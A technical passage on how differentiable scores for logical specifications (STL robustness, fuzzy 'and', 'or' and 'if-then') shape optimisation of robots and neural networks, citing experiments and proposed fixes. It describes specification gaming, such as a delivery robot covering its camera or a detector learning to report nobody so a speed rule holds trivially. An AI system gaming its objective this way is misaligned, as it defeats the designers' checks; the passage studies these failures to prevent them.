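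Product logic needs inputs between 0 and 1. A designer could grade each requirement by the fraction achieved, capped at 1. For distance, this is the distance kept divided by 2 m, and for speed or time, it is the limit divided by the actual value. The designer could instead use 0.5 plus half the normalized margin, which gives 0.5 to a run exactly on the limit.

The table applies all of these to Runs A and C and to the two runs on the narrow street.

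| Rule | Run A | Run C | Street, one limit broken | Street, all three broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | 0.197 | -0.100 | -0.801 | -1.77 |
| AGM, normalized margins | 0.134 | -0.003 | -0.027 | -0.037 |
| Weighted operator, ν = 3 | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.80 | -0.73 |
| Product of capped fractions | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Product, limit at 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.111 |

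Unlike the minimum, log-sum-exp and AGM separate the two street runs. The weighted operator also separates them but ranks them in the wrong order. The product in the last row ranks Run C above Run A, with the same compensation as the plain mean, so the product's ranking depends on how the designer converts margins into truth values.

Capped fractions avoid that error because a satisfied requirement can't score above 1, but they also give no credit for extra clearance. Products also shrink as requirements are added, so ten requirements that are each 0.9 true score only 0.35. The slope for any one requirement is the product of all the other scores. With ten half-true requirements, that slope is about 0.002, so an optimizer gets almost no guidance early in training, when most requirements are far from true.

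### How smoothing makes a failed run look successful

Log-sum-exp underestimates a minimum, so a positive score for "and" or "always" can be trusted. The matching formula for a maximum overestimates it by up to ln(m)/k for m terms, so a positive score from that formula can be wrong. The overestimate is largest when all the terms are equal.

For "eventually at the door" over 100 time steps, the error can be as large as ln(100)/10, or 0.46, even with k = 10. A robot that stays parked 10 cm outside the delivery area for all 100 steps scores 0.36, and it would score above zero anywhere less than 46 cm outside, even though it never reaches the area.

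Raising k shrinks the error, but getting it below 1 cm here requires a k of about 460. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) point out in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a large k makes the exponentials grow rapidly and the calculation unstable. A designer can instead accept only scores above the worst-case error. This restores the guarantee but rejects some good runs.

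The newest evidence that optimizers find this error comes from *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), which studies rules containing "until", such as "stay out of the zone a person reaches into until you have picked up the part". For each moment at which the pick could count, a program takes the lowest of the pick margin at that moment and all the zone margins so far. The rule's score is the maximum of these values. If the arm enters the zone by 2 cm before the first moment at which the pick could count, all of the values are -0.02 or lower. This can produce a hundred tied values, and log-sum-exp overestimates the maximum most when the values are tied.

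In simulation, log-sum-exp gave positive scores to trajectories that violated the specification, for a wheeled robot and for a seven-joint arm working beside a person. Damera and colleagues then used an optimizer to minimize the wheeled robot's effort while keeping the smoothed score above a threshold, and the resulting trajectory broke the specification. Effort is lowest near the edge of what the score permits, so minimizing it pushed the optimizer toward the region where the score was wrong.

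### Approximations that stay on the safe side

Gilpin and colleagues keep log-sum-exp for the minimum and replace the maximum by a weighted average:

(a₁e^(ka₁) + … + aₘe^(kaₘ)) / (e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ))

An average can't exceed its largest value, so the robot parked 10 cm outside the delivery area now scores -0.1 for any k. Both approximations underestimate the exact score, so a positive score proves that the run satisfies the formula.

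A negative score doesn't establish whether a run meets its requirements. Three requirements that each have a margin of 0.2 give -0.90 with k = 1, even though the run meets all of them. Only a positive score guarantees that every requirement is met, although that is usually the guarantee that matters for safety. A planner that relies on the score may therefore reject good runs. For a robot that had to pass through a narrow tunnel, Gilpin and colleagues raised k from 2 to 10, because the planner would have missed the solution with a more conservative score.

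They also compared the measures on a navigation task with an obstacle, an intermediate target and a goal, using random starting positions. The mean true margin was 0.174 with their measure and -0.120 with log-sum-exp, so the average log-sum-exp trajectory violated the specification. AGM did far worse, at -5.467, which they attribute to its many local optima and lack of smoothness. However, they ran AGM with a different solver, which stopped after about half a second instead of 12 seconds, so this figure is weak evidence against AGM itself.

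Han and colleagues prove that the error in this measure can't be eliminated in general. With two or more parts, the smoothed minimum is always strictly below the true one. Instead of approximating, they give the solver extra variables. To keep the minimum at or above δ, they require every part to be at least δ. To keep the maximum at or above δ, they require non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of the parts at least δ, which is possible exactly when the largest part is at least δ. The new problem is smooth and has the same best score as the original, although a solver may still fail to find it. Masking at the optimum also remains, because the score is still the minimum.

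Subtracting the largest possible error from log-sum-exp makes it safe for a maximum, but it still spreads the gradient among samples with similar values. This becomes a problem over long time windows, which can contain many such samples. In the robot-arm simulation, lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds cut the violating samples' share of the gradient from 0.22 to 0.04, so a gradient method responds mostly to moments when nothing is wrong.

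Damera and colleagues address this with sparsemax, a rule that divides the weight among samples near the extreme value and gives all others exactly zero. For a single minimum or maximum, its error is at most γ/2, where γ is a smoothing constant, however many samples the window contains. In the arm simulation, the violating samples kept all the weight at every length. Giving the other samples zero weight brings back masking, by design. Averaging methods are meant to give every part some influence, which conflicts with sparsemax's focus on the failing parts, so a designer has to decide which the task needs. The lower bound also covers only the sampled moments, not what the robot does between them.

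### What AGM rewards among successful runs

AGM never gives a positive score to a failed run or a negative score to a successful one, but among successful runs it behaves much like an ordinary average. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) justifies the geometric mean for "and" and "always" by its sensitivity to unevenness, which should let a single near-violation pull the score down. But AGM adds 1 to every margin before multiplying, which removes most of that sensitivity. Run A's normalized margins have an arithmetic mean of 0.140 and an AGM score of 0.134, while their geometric mean without the added 1 would be 0.084.

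An optimizer can therefore trade clearance for a higher score. A run that keeps 2.1 m from people, drives at 3 m/s and arrives at 49 s scores 0.148, higher than Run A, although its clearance margin is half as large. An AGM score above 0.1 doesn't guarantee a margin of 0.1 on any particular requirement.

The score also jumps at the boundary. If Run A's clearance margin shrinks to 1 cm and nothing else changes, AGM still gives 0.127, but at a margin of zero it gives 0.

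For "eventually", AGM averages the satisfied moments over the whole window, so a robot scores higher by staying in the target region than by passing through it. Mehdipour and colleagues intended this, and it helped in a test with random disturbances. They optimized a robot's controls for two target regions, then ran 100 simulations with noise added to the controls. The controls optimized with log-sum-exp failed in 58% of cases, and those optimized with AGM failed in 41%. The AGM robot stayed in each region for several steps, so a disturbance at one step did less harm. But the formula required only a visit, so AGM would reward the wrong behavior if the designer wanted the robot to move on quickly.

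*Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also spreads credit, using generalized means to give all relevant parts and time samples some of the gradient, which reduces masking.

### Why no "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that a learner would want from an "and":

- it is sound;
- it is idempotent ("p and p" scores the same as p) and ignores the order of the parts;
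- it is weakly smooth, meaning continuous everywhere and free of kinks except where two parts tie for lowest;
- it has the shadow-lifting property;
- its value lies between the lowest and highest part;
- multiplying every part by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number.

Shadow-lifting requires only that when all parts have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them raises the total. It requires nothing when the scores differ, so the weighted operator can have this property and still give almost no weight to Run A's speed and arrival margins (e^(-87) and e^(-147)).

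No "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose one part scores exactly 0 and the other is positive. A sound score must change sign as the first part crosses zero, so if it is continuous, it must equal 0 there. Starting from the point where both parts are 0, raising either part alone therefore leaves the score at 0. If the score were smooth, raising both parts by a tiny ε would also leave it unchanged to first order, but idempotence requires it to rise by exactly ε.

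No rule in the table is both fully smooth and idempotent. The minimum and AGM aren't smooth, log-sum-exp and the product aren't idempotent, and the weighted operator is only weakly smooth.

Shadow-lifting also conflicts with the freedom to regroup. If duplicates and grouping made no difference, the lists (1, 1, 1+ε) and (1, 1+ε, 1+ε) would both reduce to (1, 1+ε) and get the same score, but shadow-lifting requires the second to score higher. This supports the conjecture by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues about rules that respond to every part. In practice, where the brackets go changes the objective. Run A's AGM score is 0.134 when the three requirements are in one list, 0.125 when distance and speed are paired first, and 0.104 when speed and arrival are paired first.

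A stranger consequence follows from requiring all six properties together: improving a requirement must sometimes lower the score. Fix one margin at -1 and let the other rise from -1. By idempotence the score starts at -1, and by shadow-lifting it then increases. But Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that the other properties force it back towards -1 as the second margin grows without limit, so it has to fall somewhere in between. With ν = 3, their operator gives:

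| Second margin | -1 | -0.63 | -0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | -1 | -0.923 | -0.928 | -0.970 | -0.998 |

The best score comes at a second margin of about -0.63, where the second requirement still fails. If the first requirement can't improve, a strong optimizer will leave the second one broken to get the best score. The same effect explains why, in the narrow street example, the operator scores the run that breaks all three limits higher (-0.73) than the run that breaks one (-0.80).

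This also affects successful runs. Margins of 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.218, but raising the second to 0.4 lowers the score to 0.209. The weighted average that Gilpin and colleagues use to approximate a maximum has a similar flaw. With k = 1 and one margin fixed at 1, raising the other from -5 to -1 lowers the result from 0.985 to 0.762.

Varnai and Dimarogonas acknowledge the non-monotonicity and see an advantage in rewarding small increases more than large ones, since this encourages all the parts to rise together. That reasoning holds only when all the parts can rise.

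### Checking the proofs by machine

Their proof of shadow-lifting was incomplete. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) completed it in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. The operator uses one formula when all parts pass and another when any part fails, and the formal proof shows that the slope is positive for both. It uses L'Hôpital's rule, a standard method for finding limits of fractions, which the original sketch did not mention.

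The same work showed that the operator is sound only for formulas without "not". Negation flips the sign of a score, which fails when the score is 0. The statement "3 = 3" is true and scores 0, so 0 has to count as true. But its negation also scores 0, so it would count as true too. Affeldt and colleagues removed negation from the language to obtain their proof.

They also compared the main fuzzy logics. Gödel logic, which uses the minimum, is sound but not shadow-lifting. The product is both, and Łukasiewicz logic is neither. Soundness here covers only scores of exactly 0 or 1, so the product can still rank Run C above Run A.

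*GradSTL* (2025) takes a similar approach with Isabelle, another proof-checking program. It proves a soundness theorem for a differentiable version of STL and proves that the accompanying program computes the correct derivatives. The second proof matters because a wrong derivative would send a gradient method in the wrong direction even if the score were right.

### The patrol experiment

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested how the choice of score affects learning by simulating a robot that had to keep visiting two nearby circular regions, each at least once every 4 seconds. The robot was too slow for one of the two likely routes. The learning algorithm tried random variations of the robot's controls and moved towards those with a lower combined measure of energy use and a penalty for violating the task. In some configurations, a feedback controller also guided the search by steering the robot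 towards the regions on a schedule.

They ran each configuration 25 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a feasible solution:

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Weighted operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the weighted operator succeeded, it satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. Without guidance, though, it found a feasible route in only 15 of 25 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that reducing masking makes a search more reliable.

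AGM's result is harder to dismiss, since weak guidance helped both other scores and appeared to hurt AGM. Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that AGM rewards increases in individual margins too much, which draws the robot towards the infeasible route. They also suggest that AGM performs poorly because it jumps whenever a requirement crosses its limit, and the learning method probably handles discontinuous costs badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because AGM has both features, but testing an average without the jump would help. If it still led the robot towards the infeasible route, the excessive rewards would be the more likely cause.

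### A comparison on a robot arm

Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, tested six scores on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach three regions during set time windows. They tuned nine parameters, covering the positions and durations of the movements, with two methods that need no gradients. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of past attempts to choose the next one, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary search. The table shows the share of attempts that met all the constraints, leaving out a sixth score that combines margins in space and time:

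| | Minimum | Log-sum-exp | Gilpin and colleagues | AGM | Weighted operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 12.7% | 10.0% | 29.9% | 20.0% | 27.4% |
| CMA-ES | 1.7% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |

The choice of optimizer made more difference than the choice of score. With Bayesian optimization, the measure by Gilpin and colleagues and the weighted operator both did more than twice as well as the minimum. With CMA-ES, every score did badly, and 60 attempts per experiment are too few to rank them. The percentages also count attempts within an optimization, not independent runs, so one early success followed by small variations can raise them considerably.

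Dhonthi and colleagues found that log-sum-exp and Gilpin and colleagues' measure needed their constants retuned for each problem. AGM needed normalized signals, which are hard to obtain for an arm because its workspace has complex boundaries. Dhonthi and colleagues judged the weighted operator the most dependable at finding a solution, but thought Gilpin and colleagues' measure could be faster once tuned. Every movement in their task was within the arm's reach, so they didn't test what happens when the robot cannot meet one requirement. In that case, the weighted operator favors breaking others.

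## Scoring "either" and "if-then": satisfaction by the easy branch

Unlike an "and", an "or" needs only one of its parts to hold, so the optimizer can choose which part to satisfy. The same is true of the rule "if P then Q", which holds whenever P is false or Q is true. Whoever wrote the rule usually had one of these branches in mind, but satisfying either one raises the score.

### The maximum favors whichever alternative is ahead

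Suppose the delivery robot may leave the parcel at the front door or in a locker. A run ends 4 m outside the door's delivery area and 3 m outside the locker's, so the margins are -4 and -3 and the score is the larger, -3. The maximum depends only on its highest term, just as the minimum depends only on its lowest, so a gradient method steers the robot towards the locker and gives no credit for approaching the door. This works if the robot can reach the locker. If a fence stops it 1 m short, it ends up at the fence with a score of -1, and any route to the door scores lower than that until the robot is within 1 m of the door's delivery area.

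Combining "or" with "and" can trap the search between two solutions. Take the requirement "the parcel is at the door or with a neighbor, and if it is at the door, it is under cover", with truth values of 0.4 for the door, 0.2 for the neighbor and 0.1 for cover. In Gödel logic the two halves are 0.4 and 0.6 true, so the gradient raises "door". Once "door" passes 0.5, the second half is lower, so the gradient pushes "door" back down. The score stays near 0.5, and "neighbor" and "cover" receive no gradient, although raising either would make a full solution reachable. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) analyzes a formula with this structure and these starting values. From random starting values, gradient descent solved it 88.8% of the time.

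They also tested a softer "or", the generalized mean, which raises each of n values to a power p, averages them, and takes the p-th root. A network learned to read handwritten digits from a few labels plus the rule that every image has a partner with which it sums to 9. Its accuracy was 96.9% with the generalized mean (p = 1.5) and 95.3% with the maximum, compared with about 95.2% from the labels alone. But the generalized mean reaches 1 only when every alternative is true. If the parcel is certainly at the door and certainly not in the locker, the score is 0.63, so the optimizer can still increase it by raising the value of "in the locker".

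### Two ways to satisfy a speed rule

Consider the rule "if a person is within 10 m, stay under 3 m/s". With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the speed, the margin at each moment is

max(d - 10, 3 - v)

and the score of a run is the lowest value it reaches. At 8 m from a person and 4 m/s, the two terms are -2 and -1, so slowing down raises the score. At 9.5 m and 4 m/s they are -0.5 and -1, so moving away raises it. As with the minimum, the result depends on the units.

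The two branches also have different maximum scores. Slowing down scores at most 3, the margin of a robot standing still, while staying 25 m from everyone scores 15 at any speed. A strong optimizer will therefore tend to avoid people. Many operators would accept this as long as the parcels arrive, since people are safer. But the robot gets little practice at slowing down, which it will have to do on a crowded street.

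The robot can also raise the same term in a worse way, by failing to detect people. In practice d is the detector's estimate of the distance, and the program has to enter some number when the detector finds nobody. If that number is 50 m, a robot with a covered camera scores 40 at any speed, more than it could get by slowing down. The robot might get the same result by driving with the sun in its lens. If training also adjusts the detector, the detector can learn to report nobody.

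Keeping away from people and failing to see them both increase d in the formula, so the designer has to change how d is measured. They can keep the detector fixed during training and calculate d from a source the robot can't affect, such as the true positions in a simulator.

Rubrics with conditional criteria have the same weakness. An answer that cites no studies meets the criterion "if the answer cites a study, the study exists".

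### How fuzzy "if-then" divides its gradient

When researchers train neural networks with logical rules, they add each rule's truth value to the training objective, so that the network can also learn from unlabeled data. The values a for the "if" part and c for the "then" part are the network's own confidence levels. The product version of "not a or c" works out as

1 - a + ac

which logicians call the Reichenbach implication. Its derivative is c - 1 in a and a in c. At a = 0.4 and c = 0.3, the rule is 0.72 true and the derivatives are -0.7 and 0.4, so the gradient lowers the "if" part almost twice as fast as it raises the "then" part.

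If the gradient acts directly on the two values in small steps, the quantity a² - (1 - c)² stays constant, which makes it possible to calculate where the search ends. Here the quantity is 0.16 - 0.49 = -0.33, so a reaches 0 when c has risen only to about 0.43. The rule is then completely true because its "if" part is completely false. The "then" part reaches 1 first only if a starts above 1 - c, and even then the value of the "if" part falls. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" under the rule that ravens are black. It can end at 1 for "black" but only about 0.3 for "raven", even though "raven" was the reason for concluding "black".

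Other fuzzy versions of "if-then" divide the gradient differently. The table shows five of them at a = 0.4 and c = 0.3:

| Implication | Formula | Truth value | Slope in a | Slope in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 - a, c) | 0.6 | -1 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | 1 - a + ac | 0.72 | -0.7 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 - a + c) | 0.9 | -1 | 1 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.75 | -1.9 | 2.5 |
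| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The Kleene-Dienes version is the fuzzy counterpart of the robot's maximum, and here it changes only the "if" part. The Gödel version never changes the "if" part, so it looks like the obvious way to prevent a rule from being satisfied by denying its condition.

### When denying the "if" part is correct

Experiments do not support that choice. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), the same three researchers consider a network that reports a non-black raven, contrary to the rule that all ravens are black. The object may really be a black raven, a non-black object of another kind, a black object of another kind, or a true exception to the rule. Correcting the report to either of the first two raises the rule's truth value by the same amount. But non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens, so "not a raven" is usually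 the right correction.

The easy branch can also be wrong. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) opens with a short fable about a system that is shown a white raven in an oak tree. Ravens are black, so the system decides that the bird isn't a raven. It next takes the bird for a green apple, but oaks don't bear apples. It finally settles on a black raven, which satisfies the rules. The training loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8, even though the bird is white.

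The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images. The network also had to judge whether two images showed the same digit, and rules connected the two tasks, for example "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Labels alone gave an accuracy of 95.0%. Because the researchers had the hidden labels, they could measure what share of the gradient pushed in the right direction:

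| Implication | Accuracy | Gradient on "then" part | "Then" gradient correct | "If" gradient correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 96.9% | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | 7% | none |

The most useful comparison is between Łukasiewicz and Gödel, because their gradients differ only in that Gödel's is zero for the "if" part. That change lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 90.6%, well below training without any rules. Reichenbach did almost as well as Łukasiewicz, with 92% of its gradient on the "if" part.

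The high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because two random images seldom both show a zero, so lowering "both show a zero" is nearly always correct. Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that a method needs more than 99% there to be confidently better than random guessing, compared with 10% for the "then" part. By that standard, Reichenbach's 85% on the "then" part is the more impressive result. But Łukasiewicz reached the same accuracy with only 3%, so the share of correct gradient predicts the final result poorly.

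To reduce the imbalance, they pass the Reichenbach value through an S-shaped curve, which flattens the gradient where the network is already confident. This sigmoidal implication reached 97.3%. In the longer of their two papers, it beat the plain Reichenbach version only with basic gradient descent. With the Adam training algorithm, both scored 96.3%, so the benefit may depend on the optimizer.

Whether to let the optimizer change the "if" part therefore depends on what that part describes. For an image classifier, the "if" part is a guess that may well be wrong, and the rule is useful evidence against it. The robot's "if" part is a fact about the street, so training should not be able to improve the score by changing the robot's estimate of that fact.

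### When most examples never trigger the rule

In *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He, Dai and Li (2022) trace part of the problem to examples unrelated to the rule. They call a loss implication-biased if it keeps lowering the truth value of the "if" part even when that value is already close to 0, and they find that most commonly used fuzzy versions of "if-then" have this property.

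Their demonstration used points with a color and a shape, where blue always went with circles, green with squares, and so on. The network was given labels for the shapes and one rule, either "blue things are circles" or "circles are blue". Before training with the rule, it predicted the colors correctly, but afterwards it stopped predicting blue for anything. In one case it also got shapes wrong, even though the training data included the right answers.

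Suppose the loss is 1 minus the Reichenbach value, which works out to a(1 - c), where a is the degree of "blue" and c is the degree of "circle". A point that is probably blue but probably not a circle, with a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, has a loss of 0.81. A point that is probably neither, with a = c = 0.1, has a loss of 0.09. The slope in a is 0.9 for both, so each irrelevant point pushes "blue" down as hard as a real violation does. Most of the points are irrelevant, and together they outweigh the rest.

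He and colleagues propose either ignoring losses below a threshold, squaring every loss, or squaring only the small ones. Squaring multiplies each slope by twice the loss, which makes the irrelevant point's push nine times weaker than the violation's. They report that the reweighted losses outperform the originals, especially when the rules are incomplete or labels are scarce. But squaring multiplies both slopes of an example by the same factor, so it doesn't change which branch is easier for a relevant example. At a = 0.4 and c = 0.3, the "if" part still falls faster than the "then" part rises.

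### Sixes, nines and shortcut satisfaction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, designed a test in which the two branches are easy to tell apart. They removed the labels from every 6 in MNIST and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize sixes, or it can take a shortcut and stop classifying upside-down images as nines.

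Their method gives each branch a cost, which is 0 if the branch holds and otherwise measures how far it is from holding. The cost of the rule is a weighted average,

w × cost(not P) + (1 - w) × cost(Q)

where w is between 0 and 1 and training adjusts it along with the network. They call such weights dual variables. With costs of 0.2 for "not P" and 0.6 for Q, an exact "or" would take the smaller cost and ignore Q. At w = 0.5 the cost is 0.4 and both branches receive gradient. The method also sets the balance between the rule and the ordinary labels automatically, where earlier methods needed a fixed weight.

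Li and colleagues prove that once the weights settle, the loss again equals that of the branch with the lowest loss. A network that never reports an upside-down 9 therefore still has a loss of 0, and the weights drift towards whichever branch has the lower loss. The method can help only if Q becomes the branch with the lower loss before the shortcut takes over. The labeled nines may make this more likely, since they teach the network to recognize the shape, while the shortcut requires it to report that the shape is absent.

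Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran a similar test on a wider range of methods, including their own. Theirs lists every elementary statement in a vector, such as "the upside-down image is a 9", and uses a matrix to calculate whether an alarm statement follows from them. The alarm means "P is true and Q is not", and training penalizes it. The table gives the percentage of sixes for which each branch held in the two tests:

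| Method | Original: not called 9 upside down | Original: called 6 | Re-test: not called 9 upside down | Re-test: called 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 27.4 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 49.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | not tested | not tested | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | not tested | not tested | 77.7 | 92.3 |

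Semantic loss penalizes a network according to how probable a violation is. DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog combine networks with probabilistic logic programs. In the original test, the network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule for 97.0% of sixes, and the network trained with dual variables satisfied it for 98.9%. These rates are almost equal, even though one network recognized no sixes and the other recognized nearly all.

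The disagreement over dual variables is harder to interpret. In the re-test, the method took the shortcut completely. That test used 10,000 training examples and five passes through them, so a difference in set-up or implementation could explain the result. At the least, the method's success seems to depend on how it is trained. The re-test also limits how much irrelevant examples can explain, because every unlabeled image in it was a 6 and the rule should have applied each time.

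Li and colleagues report gains on three other tasks. When reading handwritten formulas with 2% of the data labeled, the network obeyed the grammar rule in 82.4% of cases and calculated the right result in 65.1%; the best figures for the alternatives were 64.0% and 62.9%. When predicting shortest distances in a network of 15 points, it satisfied the geometric constraints 69.0% of the time, compared with 65.3%. When classifying photographs, it satisfied the constraint in 81% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of network, compared with 62% to 78%. These results are not broken down by branch, so they are weaker evidence about shortcuts.

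Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to giving each statement its own entry, which forces the network to commit to an answer. Explicit entries can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP also has them and recognized none of the sixes, and Takemura and Inoue accept that they are not enough alone. Takemura and Inoue's matrix also uses the Łukasiewicz rule for "and", which pushes equally on both branches and may contribute. When they reversed the test and hid the nines, their method recognized 65.6% of them, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog.

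### Rules that hold for the wrong concepts

Takemura and Inoue distinguish these trivially satisfied constraints from what they call cognition shortcuts, in which the network satisfies the rules properly but has learned the wrong concepts. In their example, a network learns from pairs of digit images labelled only with their sums. The training data contains only four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

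The sums determine 0 and 1 but not the other digits. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 also gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. So does one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. The rules apply to every example and are satisfied each time, so balancing the gradient between "if" and "then" would make no difference.

The natural remedy is to add more rules. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the 2, and with it the 3 and the 4. This raised NeurASP's accuracy from 41.1% to 97.4% and the matrix method's from 41.1% to 68.3%. Two more combinations brought the matrix method to 99.5%. Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy logic, stayed at 19.1% throughout. After the first extra rule, only one reading was consistent with the sums, so ambiguity can't explain that failure.

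A delivery robot could make the same kind of mistake. If everyone it meets in training is standing next to a parked car, it may learn to slow down for parked cars. It would then obey the speed rule until it met someone with no parked car nearby.

### Checking whether a rule was ever triggered

Engineers who verify hardware designs by computer have long dealt with rules that hold trivially. For example, a chip that never sends a request satisfies "every request eventually gets an answer". They find these cases with vacuity checks, which change part of a formula and test it again. If "whenever P, Q" still holds when Q is replaced with "false", then P never happened. If it still holds when P is replaced with "true", then Q always held, so the condition made no difference. For the robot, the two altered rules are "nobody is ever within 10 m" and "the speed is always under 3 m/s".

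A hardware verifier can often cover every possible behavior of a design, but the designer of a trained policy usually has only a sample of runs, so the check becomes a count. Suppose that three policies make the same deliveries, and that fixed cameras along the route record who actually comes within 10 m of the robot:

| Policy | Encounters, fixed cameras | Encounters, robot's detector | Encounters under 3 m/s | Rule satisfied, robot's readings |
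|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 300 | 300 | 300 | always |
| Keeps away | 10 | 10 | 10 | always |
| Covers its camera | 300 | 0 | 40 | always |

The last column is the same for all three policies. Comparing the two encounter counts reveals the covered camera. If encounters were counted only by the robot's own detector, the policy with the covered camera would look extremely cautious.

The policy that keeps away has few encounters, which isn't a fault in itself but leaves little evidence of how the robot behaves near people. If encounters are independent, a policy that breaks the rule in 26% of them would still get through ten without a violation about once in 20 tries. A policy that breaks it in 1% of encounters would have about the same chance of getting through 300. The designer can get better evidence by staging encounters that the robot can't avoid, such as having someone step out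 of a doorway in front of it.

With margins, the designer can also record which branch had the higher value at each moment. If a run's score comes entirely from d - 10, the run gives no evidence that the robot slows down when it should. The separate percentages for the sixes similarly show whether a neural network follows the rule when it applies, because the researchers measured them on images that should trigger the rule.

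A vacuity check won't find the misread digits, because in that case the rules apply and hold every time. Finding them requires some labeled examples of the concepts themselves.

The trigger count is also safer as a diagnostic than as part of the reward. If the designer rewards the robot for triggering the rule, the robot can raise its score by driving slowly up to as many pedestrians as possible.

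## Deciding how much margin to reward and how hard to push

Even when a specification has only one requirement, with nothing to mask and no easy branch, the designer must decide how much a surplus is worth. Under the standard STL rules, every extra metre of clearance adds the same amount to the score, whether or not it is needed. An optimizer can therefore raise its average score by over-satisfying the requirement in easy runs, and may accept some failures in return, a problem called margin inflation.

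### A better average with more collisions

Suppose that the delivery robot only has to stay 2 m from people and that it can take two routes. Policy 1 keeps to the pavement and never comes closer than 3 m, so its margin is always 1. Policy 2 cuts across a car park. In nine runs out of ten the nearest person is 7 m away, which gives a margin of 5. In the tenth, the robot hits someone stepping out from behind a van. A distance of 0 gives a margin of -2, so the mean margin is

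0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (-2) = 4.3

An optimizer that maximizes the expected margin chooses the car park, although the score has the correct sign on every run. The extra 4 m in the easy runs raises the average by 3.6 compared with the pavement, and the collisions lower it by only 0.3.

Capping each run's margin at 1 reverses the ranking. Policy 1 still scores 1, while Policy 2 scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-2) = 0.7. The cap has to be fairly close to the margin the safe route can achieve. Policy 2 wins again if the cap is above about 1.33. With a cap of 1.5, for example, it scores 1.15.

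The program also has to cap each run's score before averaging. If it averages first and then caps the result, both policies score 1, and maximizing the score does nothing to prevent the collisions.

A capped score still differs from the probability of success because it weights violations by their depth. A policy that hits someone in 20% of runs and otherwise reaches the cap scores 0.4. One that comes 10 cm too close in 40% of runs and otherwise reaches the cap scores 0.56, although it fails twice as often. Many designers would agree with that ranking, since a collision is far worse than a 10 cm intrusion. It is harder to justify accepting a collision to get 7 m of clearance instead of 3 m, as an uncapped score can.

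### From an average score to a probability

A short argument by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner connects the two quantities. Let U be the score of a run, and suppose that U is never positive when the run violates the specification. Let U* be the highest score that any feasible run can reach. Successful runs contribute at most U* each to the average and failed runs contribute at most 0, so the average can't exceed U* times the probability of success. Dividing by U* gives

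probability of success ≥ average U / U*

In their method U is the final margin, scaled and discounted, minus the penalty for safety violations. The argument works for any score that meets the same conditions, including a capped one. If 5 is the highest margin available, the two routes give these figures:

| | Actual success rate | Bound without a cap | Bound with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
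| Policy 2 | 90% | 86% | 70% |

The cap makes the bound exact for Policy 1, where it was nearly useless before, but looser for Policy 2. The bound loses accuracy when successful runs score below U* and when failed runs score below 0. Capping at 1 removes the first problem but worsens the second, because a collision's score of -2 is now twice the size of U* instead of two-fifths of it. If the designer also raises every negative score to 0, the bound is exact for both policies, but the optimizer no longer gets any guidance from failed runs.

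The bound is more useful for understanding the objective than for certifying a policy, because a designer who can simulate many runs can count successes instead. It also shows a practical advantage of caps. If some run can reach the cap, U* equals the cap, and the designer doesn't have to work out the largest margin that the system could physically reach.

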